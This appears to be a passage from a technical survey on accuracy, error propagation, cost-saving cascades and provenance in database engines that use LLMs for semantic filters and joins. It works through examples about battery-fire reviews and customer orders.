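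When an engine measures precision separately for each operator, the result also depends on the order of the operators. A filter that accepts 95% of matching rows and 5% of the others has a precision of 0.95 if half of its input matches, but only 0.16 if 1% matches. Running another filter first can raise its precision by removing mostly non-matching rows. This is one reason thresholds fitted to a plan's own rows change with the plan.

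Semantic joins are especially prone to low precision because most pairs don't match. Suppose two tables have 500 rows each, every row has exactly one partner, and the model finds all 500 true pairs but wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others. The join then returns about 250 false pairs, and its precision is 0.67. With 4,000 rows per table, the same error rate produces about 16,000 false pairs and 4,000 true ones, so precision drops to 0.20. When Lao and colleagues enlarged the tables in their benchmark, quality fell for every engine in the two scenarios with expensive joins, which used fashion products and Wikipedia data. False pairs could explain this decline, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

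### When the query removes duplicates

Ann bought the products reviewed in r₂ and r₄. Suppose the engine accepts both reviews. If the query keeps duplicates, the expected number of correct rows for her is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If it removes duplicates, Ann is a correct answer when at least one of the reviews reports a fire, which has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. Rejecting r₄ would lower the expected number of correct rows by 0.3 with duplicates but by only 0.03 without them, because one correct derivation is enough to make an answer correct.

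Lao and colleagues saw this effect in a query for cities where zebras and impalas both occur. Quality rose slightly with more photographs, since the engines had more chances to recognise at least one of each animal in a city. More photographs also give more chances of a false detection. But the dataset has only five cities, so with enough photographs all five may belong in the answer, and false detections could then not add a wrong city.

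Calculating such probabilities is a familiar problem in the theory of probabilistic databases, where each row exists with some probability. An engine can treat a semantic filter's verdicts as an uncertain table, using the confidence in each verdict as its probability. If the query keeps duplicates, the expected numbers of correct, false and missing rows are sums of products that can be computed in polynomial time. If it removes duplicates, the difficulty depends on the query's structure.

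A conjunctive query joins tables and links all its conditions with AND. Dalvi and Suciu proved in *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures* that, for any such query, calculating the probability of an answer either takes polynomial time in the size of the database or is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, and a polynomial-time method for any #P-complete problem would also solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

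A query that uses each table only once is easy if, for every two variables, one occurs in every table where the other does, or the two never occur in the same table. Dalvi and Suciu call such queries hierarchical.

**An easy query.** Is there a product x with a fire review, R(x), and an order y of that product whose notes report the same defect, S(x, y)? The variable x occurs in R and S, and y only in S, so one list contains the other. Suppose product A has a confidence of 0.9 and two orders with 0.5 each, and product B has a confidence of 0.3 and one order with 0.8:

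```text
A             0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)        = 0.675
B             0.3 × 0.8                    = 0.240
at least one  1 − (1 − 0.675)(1 − 0.240)   = 0.753
```

The calculation works because the products share no decisions, so it handles each product once and then combines the results.

**A hard query.** Now let y be a customer, and add a third condition T(y), that the customer's profile mentions young children. The query is R(x), S(x, y), T(y). The variable x occurs in R and S, and y in S and T. These lists overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose Ann and Ben both bought A, only Ben bought B, and both profiles have a confidence of 0.5. To keep the numbers small, let the purchases be certain. Treating the three purchases as independent gives 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.743, which is wrong, because the decision about Ben affects both products and the decision about A affects both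 customers. The correct calculation treats the two cases for Ben separately:

```text
Ben has children      0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7)  = 0.465
Ben has none          0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5        = 0.225
total                                        = 0.690
```

Two cases are manageable, but each additional shared decision can double the number of cases, so this method fails on a table with thousands of customers.

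The simple test does not cover every query that uses a table twice. For example, finding a chain of two links in one table, R(x, y), R(y, z), passes the test but is hard. Kim extends the result to semantic queries in which every table has a semantic filter, but leaves open exactly which queries are easy and which are hard when only some tables have one. The retailer's list of distinct customers is easy because only the products vary for any one customer. A query that removes duplicates after a chain of two semantic joins would be hard.

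The difficulty is in predicting the quality of the answer, and the query itself is no harder to run than before. An engine can also estimate the probability by sampling. Dalvi and Suciu's system, MystiQ, did this for hard queries, which took minutes instead of seconds.

### Counts, groups and negation

Kim's theory does not yet cover aggregation or negation, but small examples show how errors behave there.

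**COUNT.** If the retailer asks how many orders are affected, the query returns 47, but the correct count is 142. The query misses more orders than it wrongly includes, but the two errors can also cancel. If r₃ had 100 orders instead of five, the query would return 2 + 40 + 100 = 142, the correct count, although 100 of those orders would belong to the wrong product. A correct count therefore doesn't show that the rows behind it are correct.

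An engine could also add up the confidences, weighted by fan-out, to get an expected count of 71.1. This average alone isn't enough to guarantee, for instance, that the count is probably at most 100. *Probabilistic Query Evaluation with Bag Semantics* (2022) studies the probability that a row appears at most k times in an answer. Even among queries that use each table only once, this probability is easy to calculate for some and #P-hard for others.

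In a GROUP BY query, a wrong label moves rows from one group to another. For example, if the model labels each review "fire" or "other" and the query counts the orders under each label, a wrong label lowers one count and raises the other.

| Label | Correct count | Count returned |
|---|---|---|
| fire | 142 | 47 |
| other | 8 | 103 |

The total is 150 in both columns, so checking it does not reveal the errors. The count for "fire" is a third of the correct number, and the count for "other" is almost 13 times the correct number. If the query returns only labels with more than 100 orders, it lists "other" and leaves out "fire". Kim suggests measuring such errors by the relative error of each count or by an F1 score over groups.

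**NOT EXISTS.** Suppose the retailer wants products that no review connects with a fire:

```sql
SELECT Products.name
FROM Products
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM Reviews
  WHERE Reviews.product = Products.name
    AND SEM(Reviews.text, 'reports a battery fire'))
```

If the five reviews concern five different products, the correct answer is the products of r₃ and r₅, but the query returns the products of r₄ and r₅. The missed fire review, r₄, puts a dangerous product on the list, and the false alarm about r₃ removes a harmless one. Recall errors in the subquery therefore become precision errors in the answer, and vice versa.

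The reversal is more noticeable for products with many reviews. If a dangerous product has three fire reviews and the model misses each with probability 0.3, it misses all three only 2.7% of the time, assuming independent errors. But a single false alarm removes a harmless product from the list, and for a product with 100 reviews and a false-alarm rate of 1% per review, this happens 63% of the time.

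### One document in many pairs

All these probabilities assume that the model's errors are independent. Kim points out that this assumption may fail in joins because the same document appears in many pairs. For example, the second filter accepts 20 joined rows with a confidence of 0.9 each, and all 20 contain the text of review r₄.

Suppose first that r₄ reports a fire. If the errors on the pairs are independent, an average of 18 of the 20 rows are correct, with a standard deviation of 1.3. But if the model misreads the review, for example by mistaking which part caught fire, it may get every pair wrong. At the extreme, all 20 rows are correct with probability 0.9 and all are wrong with probability 0.1. The average is still 18, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are independent, but the spread is larger.

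Correlation between the two decisions in one witness, however, also changes the average. Kim's figure of 5.4 lost rows comes from multiplying the 0.3 for the review by the 0.9 for each pair, which gives 0.27 per row. But both decisions depend on the same text, so they may not be independent. If we know only the two separate probabilities, the chance that both conditions hold can range from 0.2 to 0.3, and the expected loss from 4 to 6 rows.

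In a larger join, shared errors can break a recall guarantee that looks safe. Suppose 20 reviews match 50 orders each and the model finds each true pair with probability 0.95. With independent errors, recall over the 1,000 pairs practically never falls below 0.9. If the model instead finds or misses all 50 pairs of a review together, recall falls below 0.9 about 7.5% of the time. Removing duplicates doesn't help in that case either, because all the derivations that could keep an answer in the result fail together. If an engine checks a join by labelling 200 pairs from ten reviews, the sample is closer to ten independent tests than to 200.

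Batching can create more shared errors. In Lao and colleagues' experiments, ThalamusDB put ten rows from each table into one prompt, so one response decided 100 pairs.

### Tests on running systems

Kim's simulations assume independent decisions and a perfect judge. Sanmartino and colleagues provide some evidence from a real execution engine. They generated 60 to 80 queries for each of five datasets, covering paintings, basketball reports, emails, film reviews and products. Each query had one to four semantic operators and ran with recall and precision targets of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

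One configuration set thresholds with LOTUS's method and split the query's target evenly between the operators, as if their errors were independent. For example, a target of 0.81 over two operators became 0.9 for each. The method should miss each target at most 5% of the time, but 7.6% of queries missed the recall target and 7.1% missed the precision target. Sanmartino and colleagues attribute the excess to the independence assumption. The excess is small, so multiplying the operators' targets was a fair approximation for most of these queries.

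Another configuration also assumed independence but let the optimizer give some operators stricter targets than others. It missed at least one target on three of the five datasets. Sanmartino and colleagues' optimizer avoids the assumption by checking the output of the whole chain on a sample. The scores in these tests compare each plan with one that uses the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B for text and LLaVA-NeXT 72B for images. They therefore measure how errors spread from the methods that replace the largest model, but not the largest model's own mistakes. In a separate check on 15 queries with human labels, the largest-model plan followed the labels closely, but using it as the standard occasionally caused plans to miss their targets slightly.

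SemBench uses human labels throughout, but its queries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of errors spreading between operators. Among its queries that combine filters and joins, LOTUS scored 0.78 on one about fashion products and 0.00 on another. Three other engines scored 0.96 or 0.97 on one about cars. A direct test would score each operator alone, then the same operators together in one query.

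Errors also spread when one LLM call writes text that the next one reads. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies such pipelines outside databases. With the model, prompts and output budget held fixed, splitting a task into stages lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. The paper attributes the loss to later stages not seeing the original problem. On a set of maths problems, adding meaningless text at least 60% as long as the missing material recovered none of the lost accuracy, so shorter input alone does not explain the loss. The loss ranged from 4.5 to 36.5 points depending on how one stage's instruction was worded. Telling a stage that lists quantities to keep the relationships between them reduced the loss.

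A semantic projection that summarises each review before a filter reads it could lose information in the same way. If the summary of r₄ records only that the customer returned the product, a filter reading that summary cannot detect the fire. The paper's remedy is to give the original input to the stage after the lossy step. In a database, this means letting the filter read the original review.

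## Accuracy guarantees for one operator and for a whole query

An engine that uses a cheap model to decide most rows can guarantee a limit on the loss of accuracy, for example a recall of at least 0.9. The guarantee is well defined only if it specifies the reference for comparison, the metric, the part of the query it covers, and how often it holds.

### What a guarantee must specify

The reference is nearly always a strong model, so the promise doesn't cover that model's own mistakes.

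*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) distinguishes three metrics: accuracy, precision and recall. With an accuracy target, the user sets the share of rows on which the result must match the strong model's answer, and the engine calls that model as rarely as it can. With a precision target, the user also sets a budget of calls, and the engine finds as many matching rows as it can. With a recall target, the user again sets a budget, and the engine keeps precision as high as it can. Accuracy is a poor metric for rare conditions. If one review in 100 reports a fire, a filter that always answers no is 99% accurate but finds no fires.

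A guarantee can cover one operator or the query's final result. A guarantee for one filter does little to limit errors in the final result, because a join can repeat a wrong verdict across many rows and the losses from several filters add up.

An accuracy guarantee can hold on average or with a stated probability. An engine whose recall is 1.0 on half of its runs and 0.8 on the other half has an average recall of 0.9, but it misses a target of 0.9 half the time. Kim therefore defines a target by three numbers (ρ, γ, δ). The result must have a recall of at least ρ and a precision of at least γ against the true answer, with probability at least 1 − δ. An optimizer doesn't have the true answer, so it can only check the recall and precision it predicts from the model's confidences.

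The table compares five systems. BARGAIN is by Zeighami and colleagues, Stretto by Sanmartino and colleagues, and SemReuse by Tran-Truong and colleagues.

| System | Reference | Covers | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | reference algorithm with a strong model | one operator | meets the targets with probability 1 − δ |
| BARGAIN | strong model | one filter or classification | meets the target with probability 1 − δ |
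| JEVDB | LLM judge | one operator | keeps the expected loss below a tolerance |
| Stretto | a plan that uses the largest model throughout | all semantic operators in a query | meets each target with probability 0.95 |
| SemReuse | the model of the engine it runs on | one filter | reports lower bounds on recall and precision that hold with probability 0.95 |

### How a cascade sets its thresholds

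Suppose the retailer has 100,000 reviews and wants a recall and precision of 0.9 against a strong model. According to Patel and colleagues, LOTUS runs such a filter as follows:

1. A small LLM reads every review. Its score comes from the probability it gives to the answer "True" or "False". LOTUS then replaces each score with its rank on a scale of 50 steps.
2. The engine draws a sample of reviews, and the strong model labels them. A review's chance of entering the sample grows with the square root of its score, because high-scoring reviews should contain most of the matches. Part of the sample is uniform, in case the scores are poor. The engine corrects its estimates for the uneven sampling.
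3. The engine sets an upper threshold. Among the reviews above it, the estimated precision must reach 0.9 even after the engine subtracts a margin for sampling error.
4. It sets a lower threshold in a similar way. The reviews above it must contain at least 90% of all matches, again with a margin.
5. The engine accepts every review at or above the upper threshold and rejects every review at or below the lower one. The strong model decides those in between.

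Each threshold gets half of the allowed failure probability. With LOTUS's default δ of 0.2, each may be wrong in one run in ten.

The sampling and the margins come from SUPG, a method that Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2020 for selecting records using a scoring model that takes little compute. Earlier cascades also tuned thresholds on a sample but gave no guarantee. According to Zeighami and colleagues, some of them often had precision below 0.65 when the target was 0.9. SUPG guarantees either precision or recall, so LOTUS applies it twice to get both.

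In LOTUS's fact-checking program, the cascade cut the running time from 329 to 190 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. The savings are much larger for joins, where LOTUS scores pairs by comparing embeddings. It also tries a variant in which an LLM first predicts a matching right-hand value for each left-hand row. The engine then runs whichever method it estimates will need fewer LLM calls. In a test that matched 250 medical articles with about 24,000 possible drug reactions, the join took 5,290 LLM calls instead of 6.1 million.

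The guarantee for that join is unchecked because the reference algorithm would have taken about 25 days to run. Patel and colleagues did check the guarantee for the fact-checking filter, running 50 trials per setting with both targets at 0.9 and a very weak small model. The share of trials that missed a target stayed below the allowed failure probability. The test covers one task and 1,000 claims.

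### Why small samples break the margin

SUPG and LOTUS calculate their margins with the central limit theorem, which describes averages over large samples. On small samples, the margin can be far too narrow. Suppose the engine has labelled only five reviews above some threshold and all five report a fire. The five labels are identical, so a margin based on their variation is zero, and the engine estimates a precision of 1. But if the true precision is 0.8, all five would match 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An exact bound that fails at most 10% of the time would guarantee a precision of only 0.63 (0.1^(1/5)).

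Zeighami and colleagues found cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the allowed failure probability was 10%. The error depends on the data, so this is consistent with LOTUS's good result on fact-checking. Patel and colleagues also describe their implementation as conservative.

BARGAIN replaces the central limit theorem with bounds that hold for any sample size. These bounds are tight when nearly all the labelled rows above a threshold are correct, as should be the case for a good threshold. BARGAIN starts with the highest threshold and labels sampled rows above it until it has enough labels to determine whether that threshold meets the target. It then moves to the next lower threshold and stops when one appears to fail. SUPG draws its sample without regard to the target and uses many labels on low-scoring rows that don't help.

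In one small example, both methods labelled 50 rows for an accuracy target of 0.95. BARGAIN set the score threshold for accepting the cheap model's answers at 0.6. SUPG set it at 0.9 and sent almost every row to the strong model. Averaged over eight real datasets, BARGAIN cut calls to the strong model by up to 86% more than SUPG. Its recall was up to 118% higher with a precision target, and its precision was up to 19% higher with a recall target.

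### How many rows an audit must read

Better bounds don't help much when true matches are rare. Zeighami and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a recall target and also keep precision high. They therefore offer a weaker recall guarantee, designed to match the original one on realistic data but not in the worst case.

A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a cheap filter has kept some of the 100,000 reviews, the strong model has confirmed them all as fire reports, and the engine has discarded the rest. To check recall, the strong model reads a random sample of the discarded reviews. If M reviews are in the discard pile and the sample has m, each hidden match escapes the sample with probability of about 1 − m/M, and k hidden matches all escape with probability (1 − m/M)ᵏ. To rule out k hidden matches with 95% confidence, the engine needs a sample without a single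 match and of size

```text
m = M × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))
```

For a recall of 0.9, the engine may miss one match for every nine it found, so k is one more than that allowance.

| Fire reviews found | Misses allowed | Discarded reviews | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 91,000 | about 270 |
| 900 | 100 | 99,100 | about 2,900 |
| 90 | 10 | 99,910 | about 23,800 |
| 9 | 1 | 99,991 | about 77,600 |

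If one review in ten reports a fire, the audit needs only a tiny share of the calls that the cascade is meant to save. If one in 10,000 does, it needs more than three quarters of them. Both cases assume the best outcome, in which the sample contains no match. If the sample of 2,900 contains one match, the same method guarantees a recall of only about 0.85, and the strong model has to read more rows.

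The required sample size depends on how rare the matches are and hardly at all on the size of the table. A million reviews with the same share of fires as in the first row would also need a sample of about 270. Sampling high-scoring rows more often can reduce the sample size, but only if the cheap model gives the matches among the discarded rows higher scores than the rest.

### SemReuse's certificates

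Tran-Truong and colleagues use this kind of audit to make it safe to reuse old results. Suppose an analyst has already filtered documents for sports and now wants those about baseball. In SemReuse, a small language model predicts from the two conditions alone that every baseball document is among the sports documents, and an LLM can review uncertain cases. SemReuse then discards the other documents without calling an LLM on them. When an earlier condition was narrower than the new one, SemReuse may also accept the rows that met it without reading them.

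The strong model then labels fresh random samples of the discarded rows and of the rows accepted unread. SemReuse corrects the errors it finds and calculates bounds on the rest. If it has accepted no row unread, the certificate for recall is

```text
recall ≥ F / (F + U)

F   matches that the strong model has confirmed
U   upper bound on the matches still among the discarded rows
```

If the bound is below the target, the strong model reads the discarded rows group by group until the bound is high enough or no rows are left. A wrong guess about the conditions therefore makes the strong model read more rows but doesn't invalidate the certificate. Each query needs a new sample, since errors from an old result could otherwise carry over.

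Across all tests in which the strong model's answers were fixed, three of 29,730 recall certificates were wrong, far below the 5% error rate that the method allows. When dataset labels replaced the strong model, an audit on a news dataset with four broad topics took about 29 calls per query at both 8,000 and 120,000 documents. SemReuse reduced the calls by a factor of 15.4 at the larger size.

The savings almost disappeared with real LLMs. On the 47 filters described earlier, SemReuse reduced Llama-3.1-8B calls by a factor of only 1.06. Running every filter in full took 94,000 calls. The audit took 8,000, and repairing the discarded groups took another 31,000. The model often gave contradictory answers on related conditions, so SemReuse had discarded many matching rows. Without the audit, SemReuse would have halved the calls but returned only 69% of the matches.

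The certificate also assumes that the strong model always gives the same verdict on a row. When Tran-Truong and colleagues ran SemReuse in front of LOTUS on a live server at temperature 0, two runs of LOTUS alone agreed on 99.97% of verdicts. But 28 of 180 certificates fell short by at most three rows each when checked against a separate LOTUS run. Of these, 26 guaranteed a recall or precision of exactly 1, which a single changed verdict can break.

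SemReuse certifies only one filter at a time. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest that a guarantee for a chain of filters would have to carry forward the absolute number of rows each filter may have missed, as well as the rows it wrongly let through. Such a guarantee can still be too weak to use, because in the earlier medical image example, the 50 images the pneumonia filter misses could be all the images the query asks for.

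### Testing the whole query on the same rows

Stretto avoids this problem by measuring recall and precision at the end of the chain. According to Sanmartino and colleagues, it works in four steps:

1. The optimizer moves the semantic operators above the ordinary filters and joins, so that they form one chain.
2. It draws 100 random rows from the input to this chain and runs every available version of every semantic operator on them. The versions include small and large LLMs, faster variants of both, and embedding comparisons. The optimizer stores each output.
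3. From the stored outputs, it works out what any combination of versions and thresholds would return for the 100 rows, without further LLM calls. It compares this with the result of the "golden plan", which uses the largest model for everything.
4. It searches for the fastest combination whose lower bounds on recall and precision both meet the targets.

Because the same rows go through the whole chain, the sample can reveal that the pneumonia filter fails on images that also show cancer. The optimizer can also allow more errors in operators where accuracy takes more time, and fewer in the others. Giving every operator an equal share of the target made queries 19% slower.

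The optimizer computes Bayesian bounds, starting from a uniform prior on recall and updating it with the sample. If the golden plan returns g of the sampled rows and the cheaper plan finds all of them, recall is at least 0.05^(1/(g + 1)) with probability 0.95. This bound is 0.91 for g = 30 but only 0.61 for g = 5. A recall target of 0.9 requires at least 28 matching rows in the sample, even if the cheaper plan misses none. If only 5% of the rows match, a sample of 100 contains about 5 matching rows, which is far too few to justify a cheaper plan. When Stretto finds no plan that meets the targets, it uses the golden plan.

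Strict targets reduce the speedup even when matches are common. Without its faster model variants, the optimizer made queries 5.3 times as fast on average when both targets were 0.5, but only 1.7 times as fast when they were 0.9. The complete system was 1.6 times as fast as LOTUS's method with evenly split targets.

Sanmartino and colleagues chose Bayesian bounds because Stretto's optimizer tries a huge number of plans on the same 100 rows, which would invalidate ordinary confidence intervals, but this doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose 200 plans all have a true recall of 0.85 and the sample has 30 matches. Each plan has only a 0.8% chance of finding all 30, but if their errors were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. The optimizer would then credit that plan with a recall of 0.91. The risk is smaller in practice because real plans share many of their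 operators, and about 95% of the queries in Stretto's tests met their targets, as guaranteed.

### A price for each wrong order

Stretto uses the same thresholds for all rows, whether a row affects two orders or a hundred. Kim proposes deciding row by row whether to escalate, based on a penalty for each wrong order in the result. In the example with five reviews, a call to the strong judge costs 50 units and Kim sets the penalty at 10 units per expected wrong order, so the engine escalates a review if the call would remove more than five expected wrong orders.

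| Review | Confidence | Expected wrong orders | Worth at 10 units each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.4 | accept |
| r₂ | 0.90 | 4 | 40 | accept |
| r₃ | 0.60 | 2 | 20 | accept |
| r₄ | 0.30 | 30 | 300 | escalate |
| r₅ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.5 | reject |

This call alone brings both predicted recall and precision above 0.9. A cascade that escalates every review with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8 would also escalate r₃, which would cost the same per call but remove only two expected wrong orders.

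In general, the engine needs separate penalties for missing and false orders. If it penalized only missing orders, accepting r₄ unchecked would be the cheapest option, although 70 of its 100 orders are expected to be false. Kim's optimizer tries many pairs of penalties and keeps the cheapest policy whose predicted recall and precision are above the targets.

Kim tested this on 50 simulated databases with 2,000 reviews each and targets of 0.9.

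| | One band for all reviews | Price per wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 37,256 | 7,164 |
| Reviews sent to the judge | 688 | 87 |
| Mean recall | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Mean precision | 0.911 | 0.910 |

The 81% saving depends on how Kim built the data, in which a review's confidence was unrelated to its number of orders. If the uncertain reviews are exactly those with many orders, the band already escalates the right ones, and using prices saves only about 1%.

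Both methods met the targets on average, which is weaker than meeting them with a stated probability. With prices, precision had a standard deviation of 0.021 across the databases. If it was roughly normally distributed, it fell below 0.9 on about a third of them. A retailer who needs 0.9 nearly every time would have to set a higher target and pay for more calls.

The same reasoning can save calls to the cheap model. The engine knows from the ordinary join how many orders each review has, so it can start with the reviews that have the most. After it escalates r₄ and accepts r₂ and r₃, it expects 69 correct orders. The two remaining reviews have five orders between them. Even if all five were correct, dropping them would leave recall at 69/74, or 0.93, so the engine can skip scoring both reviews. When a few reviews had most of the orders, Kim's simulated engine left 60% of the reviews unscored.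 The total cost fell by only 7%, since most of it came from judge calls and later processing. It fell by 34% when each call to the cheap model cost ten times as much.

### What calibration buys and how it fails

LOTUS, BARGAIN and Kim's method all use a cheap model's confidence scores. In the LOTUS and BARGAIN cascades, the strong model's labels determine the thresholds, and the scores only have to rank the rows. Zeighami and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, although the engine then finds fewer matches or makes more calls to the strong model. The guarantee in Kim's method depends on the scores being calibrated, because the predicted recall and precision are sums of confidences, but the optimizer can compare plans for a query without any labels.

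Kim's simulations made the model overconfident by multiplying the logit of each confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2.5, which turns 0.8 into 0.97 and 0.3 into 0.11. The engine accepts every review with a confidence of at least 0.9 without checking it, so it now accepts reviews with a predicted error rate of 3% and an actual error rate of 20%. As a result, precision was 0.87 instead of the predicted 0.98.

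A small labelled sample can correct the prediction. Kim uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that adds the average error on labelled examples to the model's own estimate. Suppose the accepted reviews have 10,000 orders and the model gives every review a confidence of 0.98, so the model predicts 9,800 correct orders. Someone then labels 100 of the reviews, drawn with probability proportional to their orders, and finds that 87 report a fire.

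```text
average error     0.87 − 0.98              =  −0.11
correction        10,000 × (−0.11)         =  −1,100
corrected count   9,800 − 1,100            =   8,700
precision         8,700 / 10,000           =   0.87
```

In Kim's simulations, 100 labels removed the bias on average. The corrected prediction was 0.874 and the real precision was 0.872. For a single database, an error of about 0.03 remained, which is roughly the sampling error expected from 100 labels.

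The correction changes only the prediction. The query still returns orders with a precision of 0.87, and the engine has to escalate more reviews to reach 0.9. If the strong judge provides the labels instead of a person, the corrected figure measures agreement with the judge.

A model calibrated on one mix of rows can be miscalibrated on another. For example, it may be well calibrated over all reviews but overconfident about reviews of popular products, where each error affects the most orders.

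## Tracing an answer back to its source

With a predicted precision of 0.9, the retailer can expect about one order in ten in the result to be wrong, but can't tell from that figure why a particular order is there. If Ann gets a fire warning and asks why, someone has to find the review it was based on, the model's verdict on that review, and the sentences that led to the verdict. Database researchers use the term provenance for this kind of record or reconstruction of the inputs used to produce an output.

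### Provenance in an ordinary query

Suppose the retailer asks which customers bought a product with a one-star review. This query needs no LLM. Each row has an identifier:

```text
Orders                       Reviews
o₁  Ann  power bank          a  power bank  1 star
o₂  Ann  headlamp            b  power bank  1 star
o₃  Ben  headlamp            c  headlamp    1 star
                             d  headlamp    5 stars
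```

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Orders.customer
FROM Orders JOIN Reviews ON Orders.product = Reviews.product
WHERE Reviews.stars = 1
```

The query returns Ann and Ben. Three kinds of provenance describe how Ann got into the result.

| Kind | Question | Provenance of Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Which input rows together produce the output row? | {o₁, a}, {o₁, b} or {o₂, c} |
| Where | From which cells did the database copy the value? | the customer column of o₁ and o₂ |
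| How | How did the query combine the rows? | o₁·a + o₁·b + o₂·c |

In the last row of the table, a product means that the query used the rows together, and a sum means that either combination was enough. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed that a database can compute these polynomials while it runs the query:

1. Each input row starts with its own identifier as its annotation.
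2. A join multiplies the annotations of the two rows it combines. Joining o₁ with a gives o₁·a.
3. A filter multiplies the annotation by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails, so the rows that contain d disappear.
4. A projection that merges equal rows adds their annotations, as does a union. Ann's three rows become one with the sum o₁·a + o₁·b + o₂·c.

We can use the polynomial to answer many later questions without rerunning the query. Replacing every identifier in Ann's polynomial with 1 gives 3, the number of times she would appear without DISTINCT. If review c turns out to be fake, setting c to 0 removes Ben, whose polynomial is o₃·c, but leaves Ann with o₁·a + o₁·b. Green and colleagues prove that substituting values afterwards always gives the same result as running the query on tables annotated with those values.

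The annotations must form a commutative semiring, a set with addition and multiplication that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, but not necessarily subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that the standard rules for reordering filters, projections, joins and unions hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations have this structure. Ann therefore gets the same polynomial from pushdown and pull-up.

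How-provenance can hold more information than the other kinds. In an example from the same paper, a query joins a table with itself, and two output rows get the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. A plain list of contributing rows is {r, s} for both, but the polynomials show that the query can derive the first row from r alone and the second from s alone, which matters if somebody distrusts s. Green and colleagues called the plain list why-provenance. *Query By Provenance* (2016) uses that name for a set of sets, as in the table above, and notes that this amounts to the polynomial without its exponents and coefficients.

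The method covers queries without negation or aggregation. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a system that computes such annotations. The system needs an extra operation on them to subtract one table from another, and a different one for aggregation.

### What an LLM call hides

If the condition on stars is replaced with "reports a battery fire", the filter still multiplies each row's annotation by 1 or 0, so the database can still trace an output row to the review and order that produced it. Anyone can check a 1 for the stars condition by looking at a single cell, but a 1 from an LLM depends on a whole text, and the polynomial doesn't show which part of the text mattered.

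Kim records each verdict as its own variable, such as x₂ for the verdict on r₂. An order for the product in r₂ then depends on x₂ as well as on the order's row and r₂. The variable shows which verdict the answer relied on, but not why the LLM reached it.

Row-level tracing is also fairly easy outside databases. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) traces rows through scripts that use libraries such as pandas. For a filter, the system compares the row numbers before and after the step. For a join, it attaches labels to the input rows and reads them off the output. Neither method depends on how the filter decides, so they should work for an LLM filter that reads one row at a time.

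Some LLM operators lose even the row-level provenance. If a model summarises 100 reviews in one prompt, any of them may have influenced any sentence of the summary. The only list of contributing rows that is sure to be complete contains all 100, which doesn't help trace a sentence to its source.

Zhao (2025), in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations*, explains that nobody can recover the exact dependencies of an unknown operation from outside, because it could behave differently on an untested input. Zhao calls an input cell's influence on an output cell direct if any change to the input changes the output, and indirect if only some changes do. When pandas drops rows with missing values, each surviving cell depends directly on its original and indirectly on the other cells in its row, because a missing value in any of them would have removed the row. Similarly, a semantic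 filter copies a review's text unchanged, and every sentence may indirectly affect whether the review is kept.

### A part of the text that gives the same answer

Lin and colleagues therefore look for a part of the input that is enough to get the same answer again, rather than trying to reconstruct the model's computation. Let T be a text made of sentences, Q a question and L a model with L(T, Q) = A. A verifiable provenance is a selection P of sentences from T, in their original order, for which the same model's answer L(P, Q) is equivalent to A. If the possible answers form a fixed list, such as yes and no, equivalent can mean identical. For free text, an LLM judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

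The full text always meets this definition, so Lin and colleagues add two conditions on size:

- P is **minimal** if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.
- P is **strictly minimal** if no smaller selection from P, of any size, gives the same answer.

A minimal set of source sentences may not be strictly minimal when a model's answers are erratic. In an example from the paper, a text has four sentences, and only the full text, {s₁, s₂, s₃} and {s₁} reproduce the answer. The three-sentence set is minimal because no pair of its sentences reproduces the answer, but it is not strictly minimal because s₁ alone does. An algorithm that removes one sentence at a time stops at this set and misses s₁.

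### Pruning and refining a review

Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, works in two phases. Suppose r₂, the review with 40 orders, reads as follows, and the model has answered yes to "reports a battery fire":

```text
1  I bought this power bank for a camping trip.
2  It arrived two days early.
3  On the second night I left it charging in the tent.
4  The battery started to hiss.
5  Then flames came out of the side.
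6  My sleeping bag has a hole in it now.
7  The seller refunded me within a week.
8  The built-in torch was quite good.
```

The pruning phase splits the text into equal blocks, here four of two sentences each, and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer, using embeddings or a cheap LLM. BLIP then adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer. The refinement phase removes single sentences, starting from the end. The model's answers below are invented.

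| Phase | Sentences given to the model | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | 5, 6 | no | add the next block |
| Prune | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | stop pruning |
| Refine | 3, 4, 5 | yes | drop 6 |
| Refine | 3, 4 | no | keep 5 |
| Refine | 3, 5 | no | keep 4 |
| Refine | 4, 5 | yes | drop 3 |
| Refine again | 4 | no | keep 5 |
| Refine again | 5 | no | keep 4 |

The last round removed nothing, so BLIP stops and returns "The battery started to hiss. Then flames came out of the side." BLIP has to repeat the round because a sentence that the model needed early on may become unnecessary once others are removed.

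BLIP adapts both phases to longer texts. If adding blocks one by one takes too long, it switches to a binary search over the ranked list. If more than about ten sentences remain after pruning, it tries removing one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one after each failure. It works from the end of the text so that consecutive prompts share the same beginning, which providers charge less to process again.

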